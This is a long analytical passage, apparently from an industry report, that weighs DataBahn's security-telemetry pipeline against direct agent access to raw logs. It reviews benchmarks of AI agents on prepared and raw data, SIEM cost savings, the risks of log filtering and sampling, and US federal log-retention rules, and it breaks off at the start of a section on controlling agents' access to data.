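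Supporters of direct access can reply that a company could keep raw records in cheap storage, as Cisco proposes, and let agents interpret them. This would preserve the logon without normalization or enrichment, but the company would also have to save the history of which machine had each address.

Storing data isn't enough for alerts, because they have to work before anyone runs a query. Palo Alto Networks' federated search supports only one-off queries, according to its manual. Dashboards and rules that connect events across sources work only on data the customer has fully ingested.

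Frequent searches by agents can also slow down systems that employees rely on, such as a payroll database on payday. *Supporting Dynamic Agentic Workloads* (2025) explains that most databases are designed for either long analytical queries or frequent small transactions. Agents exploring data instead send large numbers of tiny queries, each about a different table or column.

Agents could search a copy instead, but then the company needs software to maintain the copy. Liu and colleagues would rather redesign databases to give approximate answers during exploration and reuse work across queries. Reuse could save a lot of work, because when a model made 50 attempts at the same question, often fewer than 10 to 20% of the steps in its queries were distinct. But most companies will keep running their existing databases for years.

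### What this leaves exposed at DataBahn

DataBahn has accepted part of the argument for direct access, since its federated search covers raw storage that isn't connected to the pipeline. At the launch, chief product officer Aditya Sundararam said companies had spent a decade moving security data between systems "simply to ask questions of it". A customer who agrees has less reason to pay DataBahn to normalize and enrich records that the customer will search once a year. Anvilogic already promises "No normalization projects" on its product page *Federated Search*, which is aimed at the same security teams.

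DataBahn's 600 ready-made connections may also lose some of their value as software companies publish MCP servers for their own products. Anthropic's directory lists more than 200 of these servers. They let an agent query a product but don't necessarily deliver a continuous stream of logs, so they compete more with DataBahn's connections for search than with those for collection.

Searching data in place could also reduce DataBahn's revenue, because the company charges per gigabyte ingested and customers may never ingest records they can search where they are stored. DataBahn could offset this by charging separately for search, but its launch announcement gave no price.

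Collecting records before they disappear and sending the important ones to a SIEM are much safer businesses, because better models don't remove the need for either. They are also the parts of DataBahn's product that most resemble what Cribl, CrowdStrike and SentinelOne already sell.

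## Does prepared data make agents more accurate?

DataBahn can sell log filtering on the savings alone. The newer part of its business depends on AI agents giving more accurate answers from prepared data than from raw machine records, which is harder to prove. Preparation changes data in at least four ways, and each needs its own evidence of better accuracy, though vendors usually present them as a single claim.

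Filtering reduces the irrelevant text an agent receives, normalization puts the data into common fields, and enrichment adds facts. None of these steps supplies business definitions, such as what counts as an active customer.

### Less irrelevant text

The clearest evidence that irrelevant text makes models less accurate comes from *Context Rot* (2025), a test of 18 models by Chroma, a company that works on retrieval for AI applications. In one experiment, Chroma asked the models 306 questions about long chat histories. Each model answered once with the full history, about 113,000 tokens, and once with only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Every model did better with the short version. When Chroma asked how many days passed between attending a gardening workshop and planting some tomatoes, Claude Sonnet 4 replied that the full history did not give the dates, although it did.

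In another experiment, adding a single passage that resembled the answer made the models less accurate. Logs contain many such near matches, because an employee's hundreds of ordinary logons look much like an attacker's logon with the same account.

These models date from 2025 and earlier, so the drop may be smaller now. A bigger problem is that Chroma chose the 300 tokens knowing which passages answered the question, so it measured the value of a perfect filter. No company can buy one, because a pipeline has to drop data before anyone asks about it, sometimes months before.

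An agent investigating an attack also searches the logs rather than reading them from start to finish. Wu, Velazco and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of search in *ExCyTIn-Bench*. They simulated eight attacks on a fictional company, collected 57 tables of logs from Microsoft Sentinel and related services, and used a language model to write 589 test questions. The agent starts without a description of the tables and explores them in SQL. A correct answer scores 1, and a wrong one can earn partial credit if the agent found an intermediate clue. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest average score, 0.606.

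The team also tried removing some of the tables, using the much older GPT-4o:

| Tables the agent could search | Records from one incident | Records from all 44 days |
|---|---|---|
| Raw logs only | 0.213 | 0.184 |
| Raw logs and alerts | 0.260 | 0.248 |
| Alerts only | 0.459 | 0.382 |

The score for a single incident rose from 0.260 to 0.459 after the raw logs were deleted. Wu and colleagues expected this increase because the questions came from the alert tables and each answer is something an alert mentions, so the deletion left the agent with only the tables that held the answers. If an attack had set off no alerts, the same agent would have had nothing to search.

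Comparing the two columns is fairer, because the types of table stay the same and only the amount of unrelated activity changes. When the agent had all 44 days to search, scores fell by 0.012 to 0.077. Many questions mentioned a time, so the agent could skip most of the extra records. Irrelevant records probably do less harm in a data store than in the text a model reads, at least when the agent can search by date.

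OpenRCA, a public benchmark, tests whether a model can use telemetry to find the cause of a failure. It has 335 cases from three systems, called Bank, Telecom and Market. Each case covers half an hour, and the model must identify some combination of when the fault began, which component caused it and why. An answer counts only if every requested part is right.

Wang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *EviRCA*, wrote ordinary software that reduces this telemetry to a set of "evidence cards". Each card describes one component that behaved unusually, when the problem started and what might explain it. A language model then compares the cards and can look up more detail through a few fixed tools. The table gives the share of cases each method solved with two models:

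| Method | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Qwen3.7-Plus |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that writes code to explore raw telemetry | 13.1% | 13.4% |
| One request with a sample of measurements chosen by engineers | 14.6% | 15.2% |
| EviRCA | 43.9% | 40.6% |

EviRCA solved about three times as many cases as the agent exploring raw telemetry and used 15 to 26 times fewer tokens. But EviRCA also has its own tools and instructions, so data preparation may not account for all of the gain. In the middle row, engineers had cut the types of measurement by 95%, keeping the most useful ones, and the models still solved only about 15% of cases. This suggests that a smaller volume of data does not explain the gain by itself, though those models had just one attempt and no tools for looking at the data again.

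A similar idea had much less effect in Gopal and Krishnan's *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026). They used GPT-5.2 to compare OpenRCA's own agent, which explores the raw telemetry, with one that received a list of unusual measurements computed in advance. Their results for all three systems add up to 74 of 335 cases solved with raw telemetry and 79 with prepared data.

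The agent's instructions may have hidden some of the benefit of the prepared data. They made the agent follow five fixed steps, which favored whichever problem appeared first. On the 148 Market cases, the raw-data agent solved 21, the agent with prepared data and fixed steps solved 23, and the agent with prepared data but no fixed steps solved 41. But the raw-data agent also lacked some tools and a description of the system that the others had, so its lower score can't be attributed entirely to the lack of prepared data.

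Preparing data can also remove the answer. In 89.6% of the Market network-fault cases that EviRCA got wrong, the faulty component never appeared on a card, so no model could have identified it from the cards.

### Common fields

None of these experiments compared how an agent performs on the same logs in vendors' own formats and in a common schema such as OCSF. The case for common fields is still reasonable. Some OpenRCA files record time in seconds and others in milliseconds, so an agent must notice the difference to put events in order. In ExCyTIn-Bench, models that wrote more working queries also scored higher (correlation 0.86). Unfamiliar tables may therefore be a large part of the difficulty, although a better model would probably do well on both measures anyway.

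The closest experiment used insurance data rather than logs. In *Semantic Layer vs. Text-to-SQL*, Ganz and Perigaud (2026) asked models to write SQL for 11 questions, 20 times each. The original database spread its information over many small tables, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex were each correct 64.5% of the time. After they added three tables that joined some of the existing ones, Sonnet's accuracy rose to 90.0% and Codex's to 84.1%.

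This is a large gain from reorganizing the data, but it came from joining tables rather than renaming fields. A language model designed the three tables specifically to answer those 11 questions, whereas people building a security pipeline have to choose its format before they know what anyone will ask. Repeating each question 20 times reduces the effect of luck, but it doesn't show how well the tables would work for other questions.

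The benefit of a common schema probably depends on the source. Microsoft publishes the meaning of every field in Windows event 4624, so a model may already interpret `IpAddress` as accurately as `src_endpoint.ip`. It is less likely to interpret the fields of an obscure payroll application correctly. Common fields should also help more when one question covers twenty products, because the agent can write one query instead of twenty. However, an agent could not easily catch a mapping error like the one that turned process 595 into process 253.

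### Added facts

For security data, the nearest test of enrichment is in ExCyTIn-Bench, which compares raw logs alone with raw logs plus alerts. An alert gives the agent the result of a detection rule. Adding alerts raised GPT-4o's score from 0.213 to 0.260 on single incidents, and from 0.184 to 0.248 on the full 44 days. Because the questions came from the alerts, even these modest gains probably overstate the benefit. Adding three worked examples to the prompt, with the data unchanged, raised the same model's score from 0.260 to 0.354, twice the gain from adding alerts on single incidents.

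EviRCA offers stronger evidence because it uses data about which programs share a machine. In one Telecom case, the program docker_006 was slow and the machine running it was unusually busy. A fault in the machine should have slowed everything on it, but docker_002, on the same machine, was healthy. The model could therefore trace the fault to docker_006 rather than the machine. Without data showing that the two programs shared a machine, there would have been much less reason to prefer one explanation over the other.

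Wang and colleagues then removed the step that uses this information to group related problems. With DeepSeek, Telecom cases solved fell from 32 of 51 to 13. On Market, removing the step made little difference.

The Telecom result is the best support for something like Reef, DataBahn's graph of machines and their relationships. But it comes from 51 cases, and the researchers removed a whole processing step, not just the facts it uses. EviRCA also reads these relationships from a short description of each system, so it doesn't need a label on every record. A company with a good inventory of its systems could give its agents the same facts without a pipeline.

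The experiments also did not test outdated facts, which could make an agent perform worse than it would with no added facts.

### Business definitions and other written knowledge

Companies often keep definitions for their databases in a semantic layer, which *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026), a survey of the field, describes as a formal mapping between the terms people use and the structure of the database. A context layer can also hold less formal notes for a model to read.

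*Which Part of the Context Layer Does the Work?* (Ye, 2026) reports the most careful experiment on these definitions. The experiment uses up to 401 questions about 138,236 card payments, and most of the hard ones concern fees. In the table of fee rules, a blank means that the rule applies to every value, not that the value is unknown. The column names don't show this, so an agent can write good SQL and still calculate the wrong fee.

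Ye gave each model the same questions under four conditions. The agent had either the tables alone, lookup tools whose definitions were all empty, the full manual pasted into its prompt, or the same lookup tools with the definitions filled in. The table gives accuracy on the hard questions, of which there were 332 for most models and 226 for DeepSeek:

| Model | Tables alone | Empty lookup tools | Manual in the prompt | Lookup tools with definitions |
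|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 13.9% | 19.3% | 22.9% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 22.6% | 22.6% | 42.9% | 56.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22.9% | 38.0% | 23.8% | 68.4% |
| GPT-5.6 | 37.0% | 51.2% | 50.3% | 77.4% |

The empty tools separate the effect of the definitions from the effect of the software that delivers them. Filling in the definitions raised accuracy by 26 to 36 percentage points. GPT-5.6, the strongest model, gained the least, but its 26-point gain was still large enough to show that better models had not made the definitions unnecessary.

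How the agent received the knowledge also mattered. Sonnet 5 gained less than one point when the manual was in its prompt, but 45.5 points when it could look up the same knowledge one rule at a time. The difference may come from how completely the agents applied the rules in their SQL. GPT-5.6 included all six conditions of the fee rule 98% of the time with the lookup tools, but only 4% of the time with the manual.

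The definitions improved answers only on fees, the topic they covered. On the 38 hard questions that weren't about fees, GPT-5.6 got 11 right with the definitions and 14 with the tables alone. That difference is too small to show that the definitions did harm, but it gives no reason to expect a document about fees to improve answers on other topics.

Two vendors found that prepared data improved accuracy. One was Cube, which sells a semantic layer. In *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics* (2026), Cube's Rumiantsau and Fokeev tested three models on 100 questions about retail data. A four-kilobyte document of definitions raised the models' accuracy from 45.5–50.5% to 67.7–68.7%. The models had one attempt at each question and no tools, so an agent that could check its work might have needed the document less.

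Ganz and Perigaud work for dbt Labs, which also sells a semantic layer. According to dbt Labs' *LLM Semantic Layer Benchmark*, three of the 11 insurance questions needed joins that the layer could not initially express. In those cases the layer returned an error, which is much safer for an answer going to an auditor than the plausible but wrong number a model writing its own SQL could return. After Ganz and Perigaud added the three tables, models using the layer answered 98.2% and 100% of the questions correctly, compared with 90.0% and 84.1% for the same models writing their own SQL.

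Companies may not have to write all these definitions by hand. *How PyDough Reached 100% Accuracy on dbt’s Semantic Layer Benchmark* (Muller-Molina, 2026) reports that another pipeline answered the 11 questions correctly in all 220 runs. The pipeline profiled the data automatically instead of relying on a hand-built model.

There is also evidence that good tables can be enough. Jacob Matson of MotherDuck, a database company, got 94 to 95% accuracy on 500 questions from BIRD, a public benchmark, by giving models only the structure of the databases. In *The 7-Table Fallacy*, axiussdc accepts Matson's conclusion that well-named tables can do the job of a semantic layer, but doubts the score would carry over to a large company. Matson's result doesn't contradict Ye's, because a clear name can help an agent find the right fee column without explaining what a blank in that column means.

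The written knowledge most relevant to DataBahn is about machines rather than fees. Gopal and Krishnan gave a model failures from one of Market's two deployments, along with the correct answers, and had it write rules for telling similar faults apart. They then gave the rules to an agent working on the other deployment, which has different machines but the same kinds of fault. The agent solved 28 of 78 cases with the rules and 11 without them. Both versions received the same prepared telemetry, so the improvement came from the rules and a few related changes to the prompt.

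When a model wrote rules from only the names of the faults and measurements, those rules led to 15 correct answers, so studying past failures in detail probably helped. A company could have a model write rules from its own incident reports and store them where its agents can read them. DataBahn could offer this as a service, but the experiment does not suggest that a customer would need DataBahn for it.

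### What Vercel's simpler agent tested

Qu writes in *We Removed 80% of Our Agent's Tools* that Vercel's engineers simplified d0, the company's data agent, by removing tools for jobs such as finding how tables connect and checking query syntax. They kept a tool for running SQL and added one for shell commands.

The test had only five questions, so the rise from 80% to 100% came from one more correct answer. If both agents answered correctly 90% of the time, these exact scores would occur in about one comparison in five.

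The improvement in speed is more convincing. The average time fell from 274.8 seconds to 77.4. The old agent spent 724 seconds on one question before failing, while the new agent solved it in 141. Even without that question, the new agent was more than twice as fast.

But Vercel did not test whether agents need prepared data, because both versions of d0 had definitions from a Cube semantic layer. The old version used tools that selected and summarized the definitions, while the new one reads the files directly. Qu credits the quality of the files for much of the success and warns that the same approach would not help a company with confusing names and undocumented tables.

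Other evidence suggests that too many tools can make a model perform worse. GitHub cut the default tools in its Copilot coding assistant from 40 to 13 and introduced new ways of choosing among them. Success rates on coding benchmarks rose by two to five percentage points. This matters for DataBahn because a gateway that offers an agent hundreds of connections could make it harder for the agent to choose the right one.

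Agents may still do better with more than one tool. Even with empty definitions, Ye's lookup tools and the instructions that came with them raised accuracy by 14 to 15 points on the two strongest models. Elastic also describes a test in which agents with dedicated database tools made fewer mistakes than agents with only a shell and files. Vercel's result is compatible with both findings because d0 kept its SQL tool.

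### The test that is still missing

None of these studies tested one agent on the same questions using the same telemetry in raw, reduced and enriched form. ExCyTIn-Bench comes close, but it removes whole tables and its questions are weighted toward the alerts. The OpenRCA experiments either change the agent along with the data or give every version of the agent the same prepared data. The best tests of definitions use data from payments, retail sales and insurance rather than telemetry.

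A better test would start with simulated attacks and failures, so that the testers know what happened. They would write roughly 200 questions from their plan of the events rather than from alerts or the pipeline's output. DataBahn would have to set its filters before seeing the questions. Otherwise it could keep the records containing the answers, much as the extra insurance tables suited the 11 questions they were designed for.

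The agent would then answer every question with each of these versions of the data:

| Version | What the agent can search | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | Every record in its original format | The starting point |
| Reduced | The records left after filtering, in their original formats | Less irrelevant text |
| Normalized | The reduced records in OCSF | Common fields |
| Enriched | The normalized records with owners and address histories | Added facts |
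| Raw with notes | Every original record, a short guide to the formats and the company's inventory | Whether the agent needs a pipeline at all |

The testers should keep the model, search tools, instructions and token limit the same throughout. Some questions should depend on rare records that a filter might drop, such as the attacker's only connection to a test server. The testers should count wrong answers separately from cases where the agent says it can't tell, because a confident mistake can misdirect an investigation.

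Two hundred questions would be enough to detect a fairly small effect. Suppose enrichment corrected 20 wrong answers and made 6 correct answers wrong, a net gain of seven percentage points. If enrichment made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur less than 1% of the time.

The test would support DataBahn if the strongest available models were clearly more accurate with the enriched records than with the raw records and notes, and no less accurate on questions about rare events. An improvement over the raw records alone would not be enough, because adding a short document and an inventory might produce the same gain. If only weaker models benefited, customers would have good reason to expect the advantage to disappear when they upgraded. To justify choosing DataBahn over another pipeline, the test would also need to include data prepared by Cribl or another competitor.

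A customer could run a smaller version of the test during a proof of concept, using closed investigations whose answers its analysts have already checked. A fifty-question test would probably not detect a gain of seven points, but it could reveal a large improvement or a filter that deletes important evidence.

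## Does removing data in transit save money, and what is lost?

DataBahn's oldest claim is that a company that sends fewer logs to its SIEM should pay less for it. This claim doesn't depend on any theory about AI agents, and list prices are good enough to estimate the savings.

### What 1,000 gigabytes a day costs

A company that produces 1,000 gigabytes of logs a day and sends all of them to Microsoft Sentinel's main tier, which supports alerts, would pay $2,480 a day, or $2.48 a gigabyte. Customers who commit to smaller volumes pay more per gigabyte, with rates of $2.53 at 500 gigabytes a day and $2.67 at 300. These are Microsoft's list prices for its East US region on 20 October 2026, as given in UnderDefense's *Microsoft Sentinel pricing*.

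Sentinel's cheap tier is a data lake. Microsoft charges 5 cents a gigabyte to take records in and 10 cents to transform them. Storage costs 2.6 cents per gigabyte per month, but Microsoft bills six gigabytes of raw logs as one, so keeping a gigabyte for a year costs about 5 cents. The total for the first year is roughly 20 cents a gigabyte.

The saving from a pipeline is therefore:

```
saving = volume removed from the main tier
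         × (main-tier price − cheap-tier price)
         − cost of the pipeline
```

Before the cost of the pipeline, this gives $912 a day if the company moves 40% of its logs to the lake and $1,596 if it moves 70%, the two ends of the range DataBahn claims. The real saving is slightly smaller because the company drops to a lower commitment and pays more for each gigabyte left in the main tier:

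| Cost per day | All in main tier | 40% moved to the lake | 70% moved to the lake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main tier | $2,480 | $1,518 | $800 |
| Data lake | $0 | $80 | $140 |
| Total | $2,480 | $1,598 | $940 |
| Saving before the pipeline's cost | – | $882 | $1,540 |
| Pipeline price at which the saving vanishes, per gigabyte collected | – | $0.88 | $1.54 |

The savings come to about $322,000 and $562,000 a year. The table leaves out the cost of keeping main-tier records beyond the 90 days that Microsoft includes. Keeping all 1,000 gigabytes a day for a full year would add about $39 a day if the company stored the records in the data lake after the first 90 days, or about $900 a day if it left them in the main tier.

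DataBahn does not publish a price, according to the software review site G2. It charges for the volume a customer commits to collect, according to AWS Marketplace, so filtering out more data lowers the SIEM bill but not the DataBahn bill.

Cribl's *Pricing* (2026), a list for UK government buyers, is a reasonable stand-in. Cribl charges 32 cents a gigabyte for its cloud pipeline, plus computing. The example company's logs average 11.6 megabytes a second, so to handle busy hours it would need Cribl's 24-megabyte setting, which costs $2.60 an hour on Azure. The total is $382 a day, or about 38 cents a gigabyte.

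At that price, the company keeps $500 a day with a 40% reduction and $1,158 with a 70% reduction, or roughly $182,000 and $423,000 a year. If it had to hire an engineer to run the pipeline, that person's salary could use up most of the smaller amount.

The SIEM's price matters more than anything else in the formula. The Splunk license mentioned earlier costs $1 million a year for 600 gigabytes a day, or about $4.57 a gigabyte. If the example company paid that rate, a 40% reduction would justify a pipeline costing up to $1.75 a gigabyte, twice the limit for Sentinel.

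Filtering can also reduce the charges for moving data between clouds, but less often than vendors imply. Suppose the logs start in another provider's cloud, which charges 9 cents a gigabyte to send data out. Removing 40% of the data before it leaves would save $36 a day, and removing 70% would save $63. But if the company sends the removed records to Sentinel's data lake, it still pays to transfer them. It avoids the charge only if it deletes those records or stores them in the original cloud.

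### What a customer can save without a pipeline

The table overstates the pipeline's effect by crediting it with every gigabyte that leaves the main tier. UnderDefense advises Sentinel customers to send firewall, proxy and other network logs directly to the data lake if no alert uses them, and to filter Windows events with Microsoft's own collection rules. Customers can do both without buying anything from DataBahn.

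If the company moves 300 gigabytes a day this way, its daily bill falls from $2,480 to $1,831. A pipeline that reached a 40% reduction would then save only another $233 a day, less than the $382 it costs at Cribl's prices. One that reached 70% would save another $891 and be well worth buying. A prospective customer should therefore improve its existing settings before asking DataBahn to beat the result.

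DataBahn's pipeline would be harder to justify for a company with one SIEM and mostly Microsoft products, which can do a lot with Microsoft's tools. A company with several SIEMs and hundreds of unusual sources has much more to gain from handling them all in one place.

### How far to trust 40 to 70%

DataBahn says it achieves these reductions "across more than 600 integrations". It does not say in the announcement whether the range is an average across customers or applies only to particular types of log. The difference is large, since a filter that removes 70% of firewall logs cuts the total by only 7% if firewalls produce a tenth of the data. It is also unclear how much of the reduction comes from deleting records and how much from sending them somewhere cheaper.

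In its 2025 market guide, SACR gives an even higher figure. It says pipelines often reduce volume by 80% or more "without losing relevant signals", but gives no measurement of the signals lost.

A company can also safely remove only so much data from its SIEM, because its largest sources may be its most useful ones. *Priority logs for SIEM ingestion*, guidance on the Australian government's cybersecurity site, puts logs from endpoint detection software at the top of its list. This software watches laptops and servers for signs of an attack. SACR names endpoint security data among the highest-volume sources. If endpoint logs make up half of a company's data and it keeps them all, it would have to remove 80% of everything else to cut the total by 40%.

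### What a model would charge to read the logs

More recently, DataBahn has argued that reducing data also saves money on AI models. Microsoft counts a gigabyte as a billion bytes, which is about a billion characters of plain log text, or 250 million tokens at four characters per token. Reading one gigabyte once with a model priced at $1 per million input tokens would cost $250, about 100 times the price of ingesting it into Sentinel's main tier. The cost would be $25 at 10 cents per million tokens and $1,250 at $5 per million.

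Reading all 1,000 gigabytes at $1 per million tokens would cost $250,000 a day. A 40% reduction would appear to save $100,000 a day, far more than the SIEM saving of $882.

A company is unlikely to pay that bill, because an agent normally has ordinary software search the logs and then reads the results. Silva's *Making agentic token costs visible in production*, a guide from the monitoring company Datadog, traces agents' token costs to the tool definitions they load, the results they retrieve and the session history they carry from step to step.

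An investigation might run ten searches, each returning 200 log lines of 50 tokens, for a total of 100,000 tokens. If the model rereads all the results so far after each search, it processes 550,000 tokens, which cost 55 cents at $1 per million. Cutting every result by 40% would save 22 cents. A company running 1,000 such investigations a day would save $220 a day, a quarter of what the same reduction saves on Sentinel.

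Even 22 cents is probably too high. A search for one address would not return the printer messages that a filter deletes, so the results would shrink less than the logs, mostly by losing unneeded fields. Avoiding the rereading would save 45 cents, twice as much, and the company could do it by changing the agent instead of the data. Elastic's *Why your AI bill tripled while token prices fell 75%* cites an audit of 30 engineering teams in which repeated context accounted for 62% of the cost of running models.

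Elastic, which sells software for monitoring these costs, also reports that agents commonly use five to 30 times as many tokens as a chatbot doing a comparable task. So total spending on tokens may keep rising even as each token gets cheaper. But the formula for the SIEM saving does not apply to agents, and DataBahn would have to measure the token saving on real investigations.

### Records that matter only later

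The main danger of filtering is that it can delete a record before anyone knows the record matters, as the September logon to the payroll server shows. SACR lists "routine successful authentication events" among the low-value records that a pipeline might drop, and Windows record 884120 is a successful authentication. A filter that followed SACR's example would have deleted it ten weeks before anyone learned, in late November, that 198.51.100.23 belonged to an attacker.

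A better rule would keep records of logons made at night or from unfamiliar addresses. It would have kept the record of this attacker's logon, but not of one made at ten in the morning from a hacked office laptop. Filters can only use what the company knows at the time, and attackers try to look ordinary.

The same problem affects engineers looking for the cause of a failure. *A layered architecture for log analysis in complex IT systems* (2025) points out that the log lines they need may describe normal behavior, so software that looks for anomalies would miss them. If an application crashes twenty minutes after a routine settings change, the record of that change could explain the crash, but a filter that keeps only errors would discard it.

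In the SolarWinds attack, intruders got into US federal networks through a software supplier and stayed for months. According to PolicyRisk's *OMB Memo M-21-31*, many agencies could not tell investigators what had happened because they had not kept adequate logs. Telemetry pipelines did not cause those gaps, but a badly chosen filter in one could leave the same kind of gap.

### Sampling and sources that stop

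Some pipelines save money by sampling, which means keeping only a fraction of similar records. One record in ten is enough to estimate how busy a website is, but sampling can easily miss an intruder who appears only a few times.

If a pipeline keeps each record with a probability of one in ten, the chance of keeping at least one of *n* records is 1 − 0.9ⁿ. The attacker in the earlier example made three connections, one to each machine, that only the firewall archive recorded in full. The pipeline would have a 27% chance of keeping at least one of those three records and a one in 1,000 chance of keeping them all. An attacker would have to appear in 22 records before the company had a 90% chance of keeping at least one.

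Replacing records with summaries avoids this failure. A daily count for each address would show that 198.51.100.23 had contacted the company, but not what the attacker did first or which account came next. Help Net Security's *CISA’s logging guidance works beyond government* reports the same concern at CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, which published a guide to logging in August 2026. CISA warns that a source can be fully connected and still be useless if the pipeline has reduced its records to summaries that can't support an investigation.

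Sources can also stop sending data without anyone noticing, and a company may mistake the drop in total volume for better filtering. If a firewall that produces 50 gigabytes a day stops sending data, the Sentinel bill falls by about $125 a day, just as it would if the filters had improved. Barmettler (2026), in *CISA's Logging Reference Architecture Is Here and the Clock Just Started*, similarly notes that federal agencies can pass an inventory of connected sources while records arrive late or with fields missing.

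The remedy is to report the two kinds of reduction separately. For each source, the pipeline should count the records it received, the records each rule removed and the records it delivered, and raise an alarm when the number received drops unexpectedly. Customers should insist on seeing those counts before accepting a savings figure.

### What researchers mean by safe reduction

Academic work on reducing security logs mostly concerns audit logs, which record every time a program opens a file, starts another program or connects to a network. Researchers join these events into a provenance graph, which shows programs, files and connections as points and the events between them as lines. An investigator who finds a stolen file can follow the lines back to the program that copied it, and from there to the attacker's way in.

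*A Comprehensive Survey on the State-of-the-art Data Provenance Approaches for Security Enforcement* (2021) estimates that a medium-sized company produces petabytes of these logs during an attack lasting three to four months. Even one petabyte over that period would average almost ten times the example company's volume a day. The survey argues for removing a large portion before storage, because redundant events make the investigation slower and more costly.

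*OMNISEC* (2025) reviews several ways of doing this. One of the most careful is causality-preserving reduction, which merges repeated events only if doing so does not change what could have influenced what. Suppose a backup program writes to a file 1,000 times and nothing else touches the file in between. One event with a start and end time can replace all 1,000. But if the payroll program reads the file after the 600th write, the software has to keep two events, one for the writes before the read and one for those after. Otherwise an investigator could not tell which writes might have affected payroll.

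This is a much stricter standard than removing records that look unimportant. *OMNISEC* reports other researchers' view that a reduction method should be judged on forensic validity as well as cost, meaning that investigators can still establish what happened. *LESS* (2024) is more cautious and stores the whole graph more compactly, so nothing is lost. It also notes that investigating an attack requires many logs of several types over a long period.

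DataBahn's figure of 40 to 70% measures only the reduction in data volume. By the researchers' standard, removing exact duplicates and empty fields should do little harm, but dropping whole categories of successful logons could do a lot. In the experiment by Wu and colleagues described earlier, an agent scored higher after the raw logs were removed, but the questions came from the alerts that remained, so the result doesn't show whether removing logs does harm.

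A company could measure the loss fairly cheaply by taking the investigations it closed last year, listing the records that analysts cited as evidence, and running those records through the proposed filter. If the filter would have deleted 5% of those records, the company would know roughly what it was giving up to save $182,000, at least for attacks like the ones it had already found.

### How long US agencies must keep logs

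Federal rules show how hard it is to decide when a log is no longer useful. After the SolarWinds breach, the White House budget office (OMB) issued memorandum M-21-31 in August 2021. It required agencies to keep most types of log for 12 months in active storage and another 18 months in cold storage, according to the National Archives' *Frequently Asked Questions about GRS 3.2, Information Systems Security Records*.

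OMB director Vought (2026) rescinded M-21-31 on 22 May 2026 in *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (M-26-14). He wrote that keeping vast quantities of logs "without clear utility" had been neither feasible nor cost-effective for most agencies. The new memorandum requires agencies to keep logs searchable for six months and retrievable for a year.

Logs are searchable if an agency can apply detections and analytics to them immediately, and retrievable if someone first has to take one or more steps, such as moving them out of an archive.

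This could limit what an agency saves by moving logs to a cheap tier. According to Nemnom's *Sentinel cost estimation and optimization*, customers can query Sentinel's data lake directly but cannot run detection rules on its tables. It is therefore doubtful that logs held only in the lake count as searchable. If they don't, an agency with 1,000 gigabytes of logs a day would need to keep its required logs in the main tier for six months. Extending retention from the included 90 days to 180 would cost up to $9,000 a month on top of ingestion.

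Agencies must also collect enough data to identify the account behind an action and the network addresses involved. The record of a successful logon contains both, so an agency that followed SACR's example and dropped routine logon records could fail the requirement.

The shorter period also doesn't necessarily allow an agency to delete anything after a year. According to National Archives guidance, an OMB memorandum cannot authorize agencies to destroy federal records. They need a schedule approved by the National Archives. Under *General Records Schedule 3.2*, agencies are to destroy cybersecurity event logs when they are 30 months old, but the schedule defines these as the logs that M-21-31 required. It is unclear how this applies now that M-21-31 is no longer in effect. Agencies should get an answer from the National Archives before they set a pipeline to delete logs sooner.

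M-26-14 binds federal agencies, with exceptions for national security systems and some military and intelligence ones. Private companies have their own obligations, but CISA encourages operators of critical infrastructure to use its guide as a benchmark. Six months and a year are sensible starting points for a company with no better basis for choosing.

### Keeping a full copy

Pipeline vendors usually address these worries by sending the removed records to cheap storage instead of deleting them. In the Sentinel example, deleting 40% of the logs would save $962 a day, while moving them to the data lake would save $882. The company would give up about 8% of the saving to keep every record, which seems an easy choice when one missing logon could derail an investigation.

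Storing only the removed records does not preserve a full copy, because a pipeline also strips fields from the records it passes on. If it deleted `LogonType` from the logon records sent to the SIEM, the lake would not contain that field either. Help Net Security reports that CISA cautions against letting a SIEM's processed version become the only durable copy of an event. Storing all 1,000 gigabytes a day in their original form would cost up to $200 a day, or $73,000 a year. With a pipeline at Cribl's prices, a 40% reduction would still save $380 a day.

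Searching the copy costs extra. Microsoft charges half a cent for each gigabyte a query scans in the lake, including queries run by AI agents. A search through ten weeks of the removed records, at 400 gigabytes a day, would scan 28,000 gigabytes and cost $140. Four such searches a day would cost $560, more than the $500 the company was saving after paying for its pipeline. An agent that knew the date could search a single day for $2.

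This is a problem for a company that plans to give its agents unrestricted access to the lake. The agents that Liu and colleagues recorded ran more than twelve queries per question, mostly to explore. The company would need to limit how much data an agent can scan without permission, and should include search charges in any estimate of savings.

Large searches also take time. A machine that reads one gigabyte a second would need almost eight hours for 28,000 gigabytes, while 100 such machines could finish in under five minutes. An index can avoid most of the scanning by recording which files contain each address. DataBahn says its Indicator Index finds known signs of an attack "in seconds", but gives no figure for the amount of data searched. An engineer could use an index of addresses to find 198.51.100.23 quickly, but it wouldn't help if they didn't yet know what to look for.

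Keeping a full copy of the data doesn't make up for a missed alert. If the pipeline sent payroll logons only to the data lake, the company would have the evidence, but the attacker would still go undetected for ten weeks.

### Whether cheaper storage weakens the case

Falling storage prices would have little effect on the SIEM saving, because storage is a small part of the bill. If Microsoft stored the lake's data for free, the company that moved 40% of its logs would save another $21 a day. The main tier is expensive because of the indexing, alerts and fast searches that Microsoft sells with it.

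A cheaper main tier would hurt DataBahn much more. With a pipeline at 38 cents a gigabyte, a 40% reduction stops saving money once the main tier's price falls to about $1.16 a gigabyte, less than half the current price. With a 70% reduction, that point is about 75 cents. SIEM vendors have room to cut prices for customers who threaten to leave, and they can offer part of the saving themselves by bundling a pipeline.

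Cheap storage weakens the case for deleting data and for processing every record before storing it. Cribl already lets customers bypass its pipeline and send logs straight to its data lake for 10 cents a gigabyte plus storage, compared with 32 cents a gigabyte to put them through the pipeline. A company could store most of its logs that way and pay to process only the ones used for alerts, which would leave a supplier like DataBahn with far less to charge for.

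## Where should an agent's access to data be controlled?

A full copy of a company's logs in cheap storage helps investigators, but it also puts private data within reach of any agent that can search it. Suppose `mlopez` fails to log on to the payroll server, and an engineer asks an agent which device the attempt came from. The data lake holds these records, which are invented:

```
ILLUSTRATION: three records in the same data lake

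logon     user=mlopez  address=10.20.4.18  result=failed
device    address=10.20.4.18  name=LT-0442  owner=Finance
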